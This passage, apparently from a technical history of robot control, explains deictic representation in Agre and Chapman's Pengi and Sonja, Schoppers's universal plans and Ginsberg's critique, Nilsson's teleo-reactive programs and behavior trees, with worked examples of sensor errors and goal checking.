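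Other developers train a world model on purpose. Meta's V-JEPA 2, from 2025, learned from more than a million hours of internet video and then from less than 62 hours of robot video. To act, the system predicts the results of many possible movements and chooses those that should bring the scene closest to a goal picture. It ran on robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of its training data, and it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65 to 80% of attempts. Octo, a policy without a world model, did much worse in the same tests. The two systems also differed in design and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the world model.

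Unlike the kind of model Brooks attacked in Shakey, V-JEPA 2 has no list of objects and no predicates, and its developers didn't have to decide which facts about a cup matter. But it still predicts outcomes internally before acting, and it stores an explicit goal as a picture.

Brooks's doubts about learned robots concern their sensors more than their models. In a September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he criticized companies that hoped to teach humanoid robots manual skills mainly from video of people at work. Human hands depend on a rich sense of touch, which video doesn't record. He also argued that the famous successes of learning from raw data, such as speech recognition, had relied on people to engineer the form in which the data reached the network. This resembles his 1991 complaint about who does the abstraction, now applied to neural networks.

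## Referring to objects by their role in the task

Shakey's software named every box, while Brooks's robots worked without names for objects. Philip Agre and David Chapman, two students at Brooks's laboratory, looked for something in between. A robot pushing a box has to keep track of it, but it may not matter whether the box is BOX1 or BOX2. A program could therefore refer to "the box I am pushing" without specifying which box it is.

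They called this deictic representation, after words such as "this" and "here", whose reference depends on who is speaking and where. Agre (1988), in *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, defines it as picking things out by their relation to the agent (indexically) and by their use in what the agent is doing (functionally).

### Entities and aspects

An entity is a thing in a role, such as the-cup-I-am-drinking-from. An aspect is a condition of an entity, such as the-cup-I-am-drinking-from-is-empty. The hyphens show that the program never splits these names into parts. Nothing in the program stands for "I" or "cup", and the names are labels for people reading the design.

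A designer has to connect the label to a real cup for it to be useful. Agre describes this connection as a set of habits. A person keeps the cup on a coaster to the left, returns it there after each sip, and looks at it before reaching for it. If a different cup fills the role tomorrow, the same habits will apply to it.

One object can also fill two roles at once. Agre used a coffee mug to hold down a newspaper in a breeze, and when he later lifted it to drink, the paper started to blow away. The mug was both his cup and his paperweight, but he hadn't connected the two roles. If a model had stored both roles under one name, such as CUP-37, a planner could have worked out that lifting the mug would free the paper.

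In *Vision, Instruction, and Action*, Chapman (1990) uses the example of getting out of the way of a car to show how referring to objects by role saves work. A program that uses names might have a general rule about every time, car and agent. To apply the rule, it has to fill in 34558 for the time, C0786 for the car and A7787 for the agent. A program that uses roles has a circuit that detects a car coming straight at it and steers sideways. It never identifies the car, because it should do the same thing whichever car it is.

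The savings grow with the number of objects. With 20 objects there are 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs, so a relation such as "is next to" has 380 possible statements. A relation among three things, like BLOCKED, has up to 6,840. With six roles, there are 30 ordered pairs however many objects are in the room:

| Objects in the room | Ordered pairs of objects | Ordered pairs of six roles |
|---|---|---|
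| 6 | 30 | 30 |
| 20 | 380 | 30 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 30 |

The values in the middle column are too high for a system like Shakey, whose model listed mainly the statements that were true. A robot that refers to objects by role still has to find the right object for each role, which can take longer in a crowded room.

### How Pengi attacked a bee

In *Pengi*, Agre and Chapman (1987) tested the idea with a program that plays the video game Pengo without an explicit model of the game. The player moves a penguin around a board of ice cubes while bees try to sting it. Either side can kick an ice cube, which slides in a straight line and kills a bee or penguin in its path. The bees change direction at random every few seconds, so a plan to attack a particular bee often fails.

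Pengi makes its decisions with several hundred logic gates. Their only memory is a one-cycle delay on the results from its visual system. The visual system provides about 20 operators, each of which returns a simple fact about the picture or moves one of six markers. A marker rests on something in the picture, like a finger, and moves with it. One operator tests whether two markers are in line, and another tests whether there is free space between the objects they mark. A visual routine is a pattern of these operations that gets information the program needs, such as whether an ice cube could hit a bee.

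In an example that Agre works through, a bee is to the right of an ice cube, and the penguin is below and to the left of the cube. Four markers connect the roles to the picture:

| Marker | Role | How it gets there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The penguin | An operator finds the penguin on the first cycle of the game |
| 1 | The bee to attack or avoid | It moves to a bee that marker 2 has found if that bee is closer to the penguin than the current one |
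| 2 | A bee to consider | It jumps among moving objects near the penguin, one every second cycle |
| 3 | The ice cube to kick | It jumps among nearby ice cubes until one passes three tests |

The cube passes if there is free space between it and the bee, it is not already sliding, and the bee is not both closer to it than the penguin is and heading toward it. A bee that is closer and heading toward the cube might get there first and kick it at the penguin.

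Once marker 3 is on a suitable cube, the circuits choose a movement:

1. The penguin is not in line with the cube, so it moves up.
2. It is now in line, so it moves right, toward the cube.
3. It is next to the cube, so it kicks.

Pengi does not store this sequence. It runs the tests on every cycle, and each movement changes the result of the next test. If the bee flies out of range while the penguin is walking, the penguin stops attacking. If a more dangerous bee comes closer, marker 1 moves to it, and every circuit that deals with the bee under marker 1 now deals with the new one. In a conventional world model, the two bees might be named BEE-34 and BEE-35, and the program would have to apply its general knowledge about bees to each name separately.

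Pengi's best trick is for when no cube is in line with the bee. The penguin can kick one cube against another so that the first stops in line with the bee, then walk around and kick it again. In *What are plans for?*, Agre and Chapman (1988) compare this with a four-step plan. Pengi makes the second kick because a cube and a bee are in line, rather than because it has reached step four, as a program following the plan would. It would do the same if a bee had kicked the cube there.

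The comparison is a little unfair to Shakey, because PLANEX didn't count steps either. But Agre points out that monitoring a plan can reveal that it is failing, not that a different plan has become better. Pengi regularly dropped one attack for a better opportunity.

Finding the right object takes longer on a crowded board. Suppose 20 bees are flying near the penguin. Marker 2 moves to a bee every second cycle, so checking each one once takes 40 cycles. If the marker moves to one of the other bees at random each time, checking them all takes about 68 moves on average, or roughly 136 cycles. Agre expected that making the operators take the objects in turn would greatly improve the program's play. The hardest problem in building Pengi was that several circuits often needed the same operator in the same cycle. The designers solved it with priorities and, where those were not enough, with duplicate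 operators.

Pengi won from time to time, and Agre judged it a little better at the game than he was. Its play shows that a small set of roles can be enough to choose sensible actions in a fast game. Its vision was simulated by operators that read the game's internal data, so Pengi doesn't show that a camera could keep a marker on a bee. Agre acknowledges that the simulation leaves some important issues unaddressed.

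### Writing a goal with roles

Shakey's goal of blocking a door with box 2 could be written in either form:

```
by name:  BLOCKED(DPDPCLK, RCLK, BOX2)
by role:  the-box-I-am-pushing-is-in-front-of-the-door-I-am-blocking
```

The second version is easier to ground. Agre and Chapman point out that to use a statement like ON(A,B), a robot first has to determine which objects A and B are. That is easy if every object has a bar code, but blocks on a table or suitcases at an airport can be hard to tell apart. The robot can identify "the box I am pushing" without this work, because it is the box against the robot's front bar. The condition also isn't specific to one building, so a designer could reuse it elsewhere. Some later researchers sought the same advantage by having robots learn such symbols.

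But the role lasts only while the robot is pushing the box. Once it stops, it can't use this condition to check whether the door is still blocked. It would need another role, such as "the box in front of the door I am looking at", which any box in the doorway would fill.

Goals about a particular individual pose a more basic difficulty. If BOX2 contains medicine, pushing an identical-looking box to the door does not meet the goal, but the role version of the goal is true whichever of the two boxes is pushed there. Agre answers that people have the same trouble. Someone who tries to follow one monster through a crowd in a video game will usually lose it. People can generally tell objects apart when the difference matters, and when the difference isn't visible they mark the object or put it in a special place. A robot could likewise look for the box with the red cross on it. Its camera could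 then detect which box is meant, but this fails if somebody has marked two boxes or if nobody marked the box before it mattered. Anchoring systems are meant to handle the unmarked box by storing what they saw earlier.

Absent objects are also hard to refer to by role, because a role needs some current connection to its object. Pengi avoided this problem because it always had the whole board in view. A robot fetching a box from the next room can have a role for the doorway it is heading toward, but it can't place a marker on a box its camera can't see.

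Agre also maintains that an agent deals with similar objects one at a time, which makes counting awkward. "Put exactly three boxes against the wall" requires a tally, and a robot with six markers cannot track seven boxes at once. Some goals about many objects are still easy. To "leave no box in the middle of the room", the robot can keep searching there and moving any box it finds until a thorough search finds none.

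Chapman accepted such limits. He wrote that many propositions cannot be stated in a deictic scheme and that people also use other kinds of representation. Agre regarded proper names as part of natural language, which an agent could use alongside its roles. Both disagreed with conventional AI mainly about which kind of representation should come first.

### Typed instructions for Sonja

Chapman's next program, Sonja, connected roles to language. It played the game Amazon, in which a warrior explores a dungeon, fights monsters and collects useful objects. Sonja could play alone at the level of a competent beginner, but a person could pause the game and type advice.

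In Chapman's example, one amulet is right beside the warrior and two more are inside a room. The person types "Go in and get the amulet." This sets three instruction buffers, which record the advice still in force. One of them starts a visual search for an amulet, and another restricts the choice to the room. Picking up the closer amulet wouldn't count as going in to get one, so Sonja selects one of the two in the room. It then fetches the amulet using the circuits it already has for walking through doors and picking things up.

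On the way, a ghost blocks the doorway and Sonja kills it. A demon also blocks the path, and the person types "Use a knife." In this game a knife can open a lock or kill a monster. The scene has no locked door, so Sonja throws the knife at the demon. The earlier instruction stays in its buffers during the fight.

An instruction adds support to one of the actions that Sonja's other circuits are already proposing. This makes the advice flexible, because Sonja can fight off a ghost and still go on to the amulet. But an instruction cannot make Sonja do something for which it has no circuits, so a new kind of goal requires new circuits, as it did in Brooks's robots.

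A phrase such as "the amulet" is a description, not a deictic representation, and Sonja has to turn it into a role by finding something in the picture that fits. If there is no demon on the screen, Sonja rejects an instruction to get one and prints "What demon?" If several fit equally well, it picks one arbitrarily without asking. If that is the wrong one, the person can type "No, the other one", and Sonja searches again. If two instructions are in force at that point, such as one about a demon and one about some stairs, it looks for both a new demon and new stairs, although the person probably meant only one of them. Chapman calls this decision arbitrary, because a better one would need a theory of how conversations work.

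Unlike Shakey, Sonja accepted an ordinary description of an object and looked for something that fit it. But it could handle only a few dozen instructions, which a single procedure matched against a table, and Chapman notes that a menu could have replaced the typing. Its vision was also simulated, like Pengi's.

### The conventions that make roles sufficient

Whether a role is enough to identify an object depends on the surroundings as well as the program. *Lifeworld Analysis* (Agre and Horswill, 1997) uses the term lifeworld for an environment described together with the customary ways of using it. For example, a driver who always puts a flashlight back in the car can think of it as "the flashlight I keep in the car" without a name for it. Because of this habit, the driver doesn't need a stored record of the flashlight's location.

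Their program Toast simulates a short-order cook. It receives orders such as an omelette, two pancakes and a slice of toast, and works on several at once. Each order is an existential goal, which means some object of the right type has to reach the right state. For example, the goal is "there is an egg that is cooked" rather than "egg 11 is cooked", so any egg will do.

At each step, Toast picks something it is already cooking and looks up the one action that takes it to its next state. An egg, for example, goes from fresh to broken to beaten to cooked. If the action needs a whisk and the whisk is dirty, Toast can wash it first. The program stores no plan and no model of the kitchen. In a printed run, it finishes the orders, sets the table and cleans up in about 100 time steps.

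This works easily if the program can keep its simulated gaze on one egg until the egg is done. But to get a whisk or turn the toast it has to look away, and when it looks back it needs to find an egg that it has already started. Agre and Horswill describe several conventions that make this possible. The last column below gives an example of how each could break down:

| Convention | What Toast doesn't have to remember | What could go wrong |
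|---|---|---|
| An egg that is no longer whole is in use | Which eggs it has started | Someone else breaks an egg |
| Eggs in use are on the counter or in the pan, and the others are in the refrigerator | Which eggs it has started | Someone leaves a spare egg on the counter |
| Each order has its own workspace, and the cook turns from one to the next | Which egg belongs to which order | Someone moves a pan to the other workspace |

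The order in which the program chooses eggs also matters. If it always takes the leftmost unfinished egg, it finishes that egg before starting another. If it chooses in no particular order from an endless supply, it might keep starting new eggs and never finish one. Agre and Horswill prove that the leftmost rule reaches the goal, assuming that no finished or missing egg turns into an unfinished one. Without that assumption, a helper could keep putting fresh eggs at the left end of the counter, and the program would keep abandoning half-cooked eggs for new ones.

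They also cite experiments by Dana Ballard and colleagues on how people use their eyes during a task. The participants preferred to look at their surroundings again rather than memorize them, and they didn't notice some changes that the experimenters made during an eye movement. This suggests that people rely on something like roles and conventions for much of what they do. The drawback is that a person who doesn't notice a change can carry on with the wrong object.

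A kitchen suits this approach because people have arranged it for cooking, with interchangeable eggs and tools that are easy to clean. SRI also arranged Shakey's rooms, but for the camera. In a hospital pharmacy, unlike in Toast's kitchen, two objects that look alike may not be interchangeable, because similar bottles may hold different drugs. By convention every bottle has a label, and a robot would have to read it.

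### When different situations look the same

Agre and Chapman designed Pengi's roles and the rules for moving its markers by hand. A program that has to learn where to look can receive the same input in two situations that call for different actions, because its markers are on the wrong objects. Steven Whitehead and Dana Ballard named this problem perceptual aliasing in a 1991 article on learning by trial and error.

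Their learner had to pick up a green block, first removing any blocks on top of it, and it could see only what its markers were on. An invented example shows how this can mislead it. Suppose the learner gets a reward of 1 for grasping the green block, and each extra action reduces the value of that reward by 10%. Every block on top costs two actions, one to lift it and one to put it down:

| Color of the top block | Blocks on top of the green one | Actions needed | Value |
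|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 3 | 0.81 |
| Red | 4 | 9 | 0.43 |
| Blue | 3 | 7 | 0.53 |

If the marker shows only the color of the top block, the learner has one estimate for both kinds of red-topped pile. If the two kinds are equally common, that estimate is 0.62. Given a choice between a red-topped pile with four blocks over the green one and a blue-topped pile with three, the learner picks the red-topped pile, because 0.62 is higher than the blue-topped pile's 0.53. It then needs nine actions instead of seven. More practice doesn't help, because the estimate is already the correct average for the two kinds.

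Whitehead and Ballard's solution was to treat an overestimate as a sign of ambiguous input. If the same action in the same situation always has the same result, an accurate estimate of its value should never turn out too high. When one does, the learner lowers the value of that input. It then comes to prefer other views, such as one with a marker on a block farther down the pile, and so learns where to look as well as what to do. The method requires every situation to have at least one unambiguous view. It also requires actions with predictable results, which is a serious restriction for a robot whose wheels slip, because the learner could not distinguish the effects of a slip from those of ambiguous input.

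In 2002, Sarah Finney and colleagues tested whether referring to objects by their roles makes learning easier. The title of their paper begins "The Thing That We Tried Didn't Work Very Well". In a simple simulated world of blocks, they compared two deictic representations with a plain one that described all the blocks. Both deictic versions made learning worse, although the researchers had expected them to help the learner generalize.

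Aliasing is a plausible explanation. The reading from a marker can be ambiguous unless the learner remembers the recent actions that put the marker there. With eight possible actions, there are 8⁴ = 4,096 different sequences of the last four. A learner that has to tell many of these apart can lose everything it gained by ignoring most of the blocks. Moving a marker also takes extra actions, which makes the path to the reward longer and harder to discover by chance.

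The result counts less against Pengi, because its designers already knew which bee to mark and when. The comparison also used a small world, where a complete description is still short. The table of ordered pairs suggests that roles should have a larger advantage with 100 blocks than with a few, but the learner would also have more places to put its markers.

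## Programs that check the goal condition continuously

*An Architecture For Intelligent Reactive Systems* (Kaelbling, 1987) does not count a robot as reactive if it follows a plan without verifying the effects of its actions. Kaelbling accepted such robots only for simple tasks in carefully engineered surroundings, such as Shakey's rooms. Pengi repeated its tests on every cycle, but its designers had wired one game's goals into it. Several researchers wanted a programmer to be able to write down a goal and the machine to keep checking whether it had been met.

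### Goals that exist only before the robot runs

Kaelbling and Stanley Rosenschein compiled written goals into digital circuits that contain no formulas, so they needed another way to describe what such a circuit knows. *The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties* (Rosenschein and Kaelbling, 1986) defines knowledge as a correlation between the states of the machine and its environment. Kaelbling and Rosenschein (1990) restate this definition in *Action and Planning in Embedded Agents*, where a part *x* of the machine carries the information that *p* if *p* is true in every state of the world in which *x* has its current value.

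Suppose a light beam crosses a doorway, and a wire in the robot is on whenever something interrupts the beam. If the wire is on only when an object is in the doorway, it carries the information that an object is there. The designer supplies this description, and the machine contains no sentence about doorways. If dust on the sensor can also switch the wire on, the wire does not carry this information even when a box is in the doorway. A noisy sensor would rarely meet this strict definition. Teleos Research, the company that Rosenschein founded, later extended the theory to probabilistic information.

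They define goals in the same terms. Let *N* be a fixed top-level goal, which they call Nirvana:

```
x has the goal p   if   x carries the information that (p implies N)
```

For example, let *N* be "the robot has done what the person asked", and let a register hold the number of the door that the person selected. Whenever the register holds 2, blocking door 2 is enough to make *N* true, so the register has the goal that door 2 is blocked, although it contains only a number. Kaelbling and Rosenschein acknowledge an odd side effect of the definition. Because an impossible condition implies everything, every register also has all impossible conditions as goals.

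A goal that changes while the robot runs, like this one, is a dynamic goal. A static goal is what the designer built the machine to bring about, and Kaelbling and Rosenschein consider it somewhat superfluous to attribute such a goal to the machine.

Programmers wrote the goals in a language called Gapps. It distinguishes goals of achievement (make *p* true as soon as possible), goals of maintenance (keep *p* true) and goals of execution (do this action now). The programmer also supplies rules that reduce one goal to others. In an example from Kaelbling (1988), in *Goals as Parallel Program Specifications*, the robot has to get a hammer and a saw. Combining the program for getting a hammer with the one for getting a saw fails if the tools are in different rooms, because no movement suits both. A special rule solves this, put here in plain words:

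```
to have the hammer and the saw:
    if holding the hammer:      keep it and get the saw
    else if holding the saw:    keep it and get the hammer
    else:                       get whichever is closer
```

The compiler applies such rules until only pairs of conditions and actions remain. It then builds a circuit that outputs an action whose condition is true, or an error signal if no condition is true. Every decision takes the same short time.

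Priorities work the same way. One robot has to avoid crashing, get a block into room 3 and leave people alone, in that order of importance. While it can push the block, it satisfies all three goals. If the block is in a corner and the robot cannot get behind the block to push it, the circuit drops the last goal and the robot asks a person to move it. Once the block is out of the corner, the robot goes back to pushing.

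A person could also give a Gapps robot orders while it ran, if the programmer had written a rule for that type of order. Kaelbling used the language for navigation programs on SRI's mobile robot and reports that it was very useful, but gives no success rates. The proof that the compiler works correctly does not guarantee that a robot will make progress toward its goal. An action "leads to" a goal of achievement if it is consistent with the goal becoming true eventually, so a robot that drove in circles for an hour could satisfy the definition. Kaelbling and Rosenschein wanted to require actual progress but found no general way to define it.

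### Universal plans and Ginsberg's objection

In Gapps, the programmer decides how to reduce each goal. Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, had a planner do this from descriptions of the robot's actions. Unlike a classical planner, which starts from one initial state, Schoppers's planner receives only the goal. It produces a universal plan, which gives a response for every anticipated situation, including sabotage.

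The method depends on regression, working out the weakest condition under which an action will make a given result true. For the action "put A on B" to achieve the result "block A is on block B", the robot must be able to pick up A, and nothing can be on top of B. Repeating this for the new condition finds situations two actions away from the goal, then three, and so on. Kaelbling and Rosenschein show how a Gapps rule could do this. For three blocks and at most two actions, the rule produces a program with five condition-action pairs. The program has no action for arrangements that need more than two moves.

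The number of situations grows very quickly, and Kaelbling thought Schoppers's plans too large for practical use. Ginsberg (1989), in *Universal Planning*, made this into a mathematical argument. With *n* independent sensors that each read 0 or 1, there are 2ⁿ situations. A universal plan for *a* possible actions has to specify, for each situation, which of them to take:

```
number of universal plans             =  (2^a)^(2^n)
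number of circuits with g gates       ≤  16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a)
```

The second line counts the 16 possible types of each gate and the places where each of its two inputs can come from. For every plan to have a circuit, the second number must be at least as large as the first. With a single action, this requires about 60 gates for 10 sensors, 31,000 for 20 and 20 million for 30. Each additional sensor roughly doubles that number.

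Ginsberg's example is stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", when the blocks can be arranged in more than 362,000 ways. Ginsberg also discusses a domain Schoppers had used, in which a baby wanders around knocking over blocks. If the first block keeps moving, a person might carry both blocks at once or lock the baby in the bathroom, and the best choice could depend on whose baby it is. Ginsberg doubts that anyone could list such responses in advance, but doesn't object to planning for reasonably likely events.

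Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that the count applies to arbitrary functions, and almost nothing people want to compute is arbitrary. The same argument would prove that vision is impossible because an image has too many pixels. To make the point, Chapman wrote a program called Blockhead in one day. It copies a stack of labeled blocks, using 152 gates and five visual markers like Pengi's:

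1. One marker goes to the bottom block of the stack to copy.
2. A second marker finds a loose block with the same label.
3. If other blocks are on top of that one, a third marker finds the highest, and Blockhead moves it to the table. This repeats until the block is free.
4. Blockhead adds the block to the copy and moves the first marker up by one block.

Chapman ran Blockhead on 45 blocks, which have about 10⁵⁶ arrangements, and it acts correctly in all of them. Its circuit is small because it doesn't represent the arrangement. It only has to detect whether something is on top of the block it needs, regardless of what it is. The markers also give Blockhead a memory, so it can act differently on identical sensor readings, which Ginsberg's definition excludes.

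The reply shows that a problem with many situations need not require a huge circuit. But Ginsberg had already complained that an unpublished solution by Nilsson relied on sensors designed for the fruitcake problem, such as one that reported how much of the word was finished. Blockhead's sensors are more general, but its operator for finding a block with a given label reads the simulation's data directly. Much of the difficulty has moved from choosing actions to perceiving the right conditions, which would still be hard for a robot with a real camera.

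*In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) defended universal plans as trading memory for speed, because looking up a stored response is faster than planning. Nilsson had allowed "plan" to be one of the actions, so the robot could call a planner in situations the stored plan did not cover. Ginsberg considered this workable but thought it turned the universal plan into a way of storing ordinary plans. Nilsson later responded by leaving some of the work until the robot runs. A program can have one set of rules for going to any location, with the location filled in when somebody calls the program.

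### Rules in order, with the goal at the top

Nilsson's *Triangle Tables* (1985) proposed turning Shakey's triangle tables into a general language. The 1994 paper on teleo-reactive programs keeps their central principle of taking whichever possible action is closest to the goal. The robot scans a list of rules from the top and carries out the action of the first rule whose condition is true. Most actions are durative, meaning they have no set endpoint, such as "move" rather than "move forward one meter." A durative action continues for as long as its rule is the first true one.

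In Nilsson's main example, a simulated robot has to grab a bar. The bar's midline is the line through its center at right angles to it:

```
1. holding the bar                          → do nothing
2. at the bar's center and facing the bar   → grab
3. on the midline and facing the bar        → move
4. on the midline                           → rotate
5. facing a suitable part of the midline    → move
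6. always true                              → rotate
```

A programmer writes such a list backward from the goal. Condition 2 is true when grabbing will lead to holding the bar, condition 3 is true when moving will lead to condition 2, and so on. A program has the regression property if every condition below the first is the weakest one under which its action will eventually make some higher condition true. It is complete if at least one condition is true in every possible situation, which rule 6 guarantees here. Nilsson calls a program with both properties universal.

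A universal program reaches its goal if sensing and action are error-free and nothing else interferes. Completeness means that some rule always applies. By the regression property, that rule's action eventually makes a higher condition true, so control moves up the list. With six rules, this can happen at most five times before the robot reaches rule 1. Using the weakest condition also matters because it stays true while its action is still on course. A stricter condition could become false halfway, and control would drop back down the list.

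This guarantee is stronger than the one for Gapps because every action has to make progress. It depends on the programmer having described the effects of actions correctly, and Shakey's planner depended on this too.

Here is an invented run of the program, with one setback and one stroke of luck:

| What happens | First true rule | Action |
|---|---|---|
| The robot starts off the midline, facing away from it | 6 | Rotate |
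| It comes to face the midline | 5 | Move |
| It reaches the midline | 4 | Rotate |
| It comes to face the bar | 3 | Move |
| Another robot drags the bar aside, and the midline moves with it | 6 | Rotate |
| The other robot swings the bar around so that this robot is on the midline again, facing the bar | 3 | Move |
| It reaches the bar | 2 | Grab |
| It has the bar | 1 | Do nothing |

Control drops from rule 3 to rule 6 after the first disturbance and returns directly to rule 3 after the second. The program has no recovery instructions and no record of which rules it has already used.

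Rules can contain variables whose values change while the program runs. Nilsson's program for driving to a location is:

```
goto(loc)
  1. position equals loc                            → do nothing
  2. heading equals the direction of loc from here  → move
  3. always true                                    → rotate
```

Suppose the robot is at (0,0), facing along the first axis, and *loc* is (3,4). The target is 53 degrees to the left, so the robot rotates until rule 2 becomes true, then drives. When it is halfway, at (1.5,2), somebody changes *loc* to (4.5,2). The direction to the target is now 0 degrees, so rule 2 becomes false and the robot turns right by 53 degrees before driving on.

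An action can itself be a teleo-reactive program. Nilsson's program *amble* calls *goto* if the path is clear, and otherwise calls itself with a point beside the obstacle as its target. The robot keeps evaluating the conditions at every level, so if the obstacle disappears, it abandons the detour and heads straight for the original target.

Nilsson assumes that some navigation device reliably supplies the robot's position. If the device is wrong by a meter, *goto* stops a meter from the target with its goal condition true, and checking the condition more often wouldn't help.

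### What changes compared with PLANEX

PLANEX tested its conditions only between actions. A teleo-reactive program for blocking a door might have these rules:

```
1. box in the doorway                                    → do nothing
2. box against the front bar, robot facing the doorway   → push
3. box between the robot and the doorway                 → drive forward
4. always true                                           → go around the box
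```

The two systems differ most in what happens during a push and after it:

| Event | Shakey with PLANEX | Teleo-reactive program |
|---|---|---|
| The box slips off the bar | The pushing routine has to detect it | Rule 2 becomes false, and rule 3 or 4 takes over |
| Someone puts another box in the doorway during the push | The robot pushes until its own box hits the other one | Rule 1 becomes true and the robot stops |
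| Someone drags the box away after the robot has finished | Nothing, because the run is over | Rule 1 becomes false and the robot starts again |

In the second case, the robot stops because the rule accepts any box. If the goal concerned BOX2 in particular, rule 1 would need an anchor for that box.

The last row changes what it means to have a goal. PLANEX treats a goal as a task to finish, while a teleo-reactive program treats it more like a thermostat setting to maintain. The robot is idle while the goal condition is true and becomes active whenever it is false, which Nilsson calls homeostatic behavior. This is useful if a door should stay blocked, but a nuisance if a person has moved the box to leave, because the robot will push it back.

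Checking the goal condition continuously also requires the robot to keep sensing, because in Nilsson's experiments the conditions referred to a model that the robot built from its sensors. After blocking the door, the robot would have to stay where it could see the doorway, so it could hardly do another job in the next room.

Nilsson warns that letting actions change the model directly can create unstable feedback. In BLOCK, for example, if "push" could write "box in the doorway" into the model, rule 1's condition would become true because of the program's own output, and the robot would stop.

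### One false reading and a hundred checks

Checking continuously gives a faulty sensor more chances to mislead the robot. Suppose the goal isn't met, and each check has an independent 1% chance of reporting that it is. The probability of at least one false "done" in 100 checks is:

```
1 − 0.99^100 = 0.63
```

Consider a program that checks the goal condition ten times a second, using a sensor that is right 99 times out of 100, and stops for good the first time the sensor reports that the goal has been met. If the sensor's errors are independent, the program has a 63% chance of stopping early within ten seconds and a chance of over 99% within 50 seconds. The robot is therefore almost certain to abandon a long task before finishing it.

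A teleo-reactive program pauses for one check and then resumes, so it loses only about 1% of its time. But it pays for this after the goal is met, when a false "not done" sets the robot moving again:

| Misreading | Program that stops for good | Teleo-reactive program |
|---|---|---|
| One false "done" | Stops early | Pauses, then resumes |
| The same false "done" at every check | Stops early | Stays idle |
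| One false "not done" after finishing | No effect | Acts for a moment |

A brief action may be harmless if the robot only rotates, but if the rule opens the robot's hand while it is holding a glass, the glass could fall.

A program could instead require three "done" reports in a row before it stops. If errors are independent, the chance that any three consecutive reports are all false is one in a million, and the chance of this happening over 100 checks is about 0.01%. The robot then finishes two checks late. This does not help with the case in the middle row, though. If a red chair in the doorway looks like the box, the next hundred readings will be wrong too, and both kinds of program will leave the door unblocked.

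A robot at the edge of the midline could also switch between rotating and moving many times a second, as its readings alternate around the threshold. To prevent this, Nilsson assumes that the conditions have hysteresis, which means they become true at one threshold and false at another. For example, the robot might count as on the midline once it comes within 5 centimeters, and continue to count as on it until it is more than 10 centimeters away.

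### What Nilsson tested

Nilsson's group ran most of its programs in Botworld, a simulation in which robots connect bars into structures such as triangles. If another robot completed part of a structure, a teleo-reactive robot continued from there. The group also programmed a real Nomad robot, which had 16 infrared and 16 sonar sensors, to follow walls and corridors. The programs needed very few changes to move from the simulator to the robot, which kept going despite extreme range errors, people in the hallways and deliberate attempts to confuse it.

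Nilsson calls the experiments preliminary and gives no counts of successes or failures. The real robot's tasks, such as following a corridor, have no natural end. The experiments are therefore evidence for continuous feedback, but they provide little evidence about whether a physical robot could recognize that it had finished.

According to the paper, an overly strict condition can become false because of the action it is supposed to sustain. Suppose *goto* requires the heading to be within 5 degrees of the target's direction, and the robot has drifted 10 centimeters off its line. At 3 meters from the target, the heading is off by about 2 degrees, which is acceptable. At half a meter, it is off by about 11 degrees, so the robot has to stop and turn.

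Bugs are also harder to notice in robust programs. If a programmer left out rule 4 of the bar program, rule 6 would often rotate the robot anyway, and a tester might see only a slightly clumsy approach. Nilsson found that such errors could remain harmless until someone used the program inside a larger one, which was then harder to debug.

Nilsson considered the amount of computation the major limitation of these programs. At any moment, most of the conditions a program evaluates are irrelevant or have values the programmer could have predicted. He accepted the extra computation because the method made programming easier. He recommended it for the middle level of robot control, and only where events are slow compared with the computation.

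The list has one goal at the top, and the paper leaves open how a robot could also pursue a goal of avoidance, which means keeping some other condition from becoming true on the way. Gapps could express avoidance as a goal of maintenance if the programmer supplied rules for which actions were safe.

### Removing statements that nothing supports

Teleo-reactive programs need a model that stays current, and the 1994 paper left the task of updating it to other research. Nilsson (2001), in *Teleo-Reactive Programs and the Triple-Tower Architecture*, added a design for keeping the model current. One tower holds the model, with direct sensor results at the bottom and more abstract statements above. A perception tower contains the rules that derive the abstract statements, and an action tower contains the programs that respond to them.

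In the example, a robot hand stacks blocks in an order the user chooses. The sensors report which block is on which and what the hand is holding. One rule adds the statement that a block is clear if the model has no statement that anything is on it or that the hand is holding it. When the hand lifts block C off block A, the sensors stop reporting ON(C,A). A truth-maintenance system deletes every statement that no longer has support, so it removes ON(C,A) from the model, and the rule then adds that A is clear. Shakey's 1971 design could delete outdated statements in a similar way but could not add the new statements that followed from the deletions.

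The robot builds any single stack without searching for a plan, and the work grows only polynomially with the number of blocks. Nilsson compares it with Chapman's Blockhead. Both solve Ginsberg's fruitcake problem because their rules use convenient predicates such as "clear" and "in the right order".

The design is weak when sensors miss something, because a statement from the sensors lasts only while they keep reporting it. If the hand briefly hides C from a camera, ON(C,A) disappears and the model lists A as clear, so the program may try to pick up A with C still on top. An anchoring system would keep C in its model while C was hidden, but also after somebody had taken it away, so a designer has to choose how long an unseen object stays in the model.

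### Behavior trees

Behavior trees came from the computer game industry, where designers needed characters that respond to sudden changes and whose skills can be recombined. Colledanchise and Ögren (2017), in *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI*, show that they can reproduce teleo-reactive programs. The root of the tree sends out a signal called a tick at regular intervals. A part of the tree that receives a tick answers success, failure or running. Two kinds of nodes do most of the work:

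- A sequence ticks its branches from left to right until one answers failure or running. It succeeds if they all succeed.
- A fallback ticks its branches from left to right until one answers success or running. It fails if they all fail.

A designer can write a teleo-reactive program as a behavior tree by putting each condition and its action into a sequence and placing the sequences in order under a fallback. The main advantage is that the tree returns success to the part above it when it reaches its goal, so the larger tree can go on to the next task, whereas a teleo-reactive program that has reached its goal does nothing. *On modularity in reactive control architectures, with an application to formal verification* (2020) places both in one family, in which teleo-reactive programs have one type of return signal and standard behavior trees have two.

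The order of the checks still matters. Colledanchise and Ögren describe a robot that has to unlock a door, open it and pass through. If the door closes and locks behind the robot, a behavior tree that checks these steps in order makes the robot unlock and open it again, even though the robot is already on the other side. Checking first whether the robot has passed through the door lets the tree succeed at once.

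Checking every condition at every tick can be impractical or impossible, so designers can also use nodes with memory, which don't tick a branch again after it has succeeded. This brings back the problem with false readings. In a sequence that blocks a door and then drives to a charger, one false success sends a robot with ordinary nodes toward the charger for only a single tick. If the nodes have memory, the robot doesn't check the door again, so the 63% from the earlier calculation applies. But a robot without memory has to keep checking whether the door is blocked while it is at the charger, which may be in another room.

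### A convergence proof and its goal test

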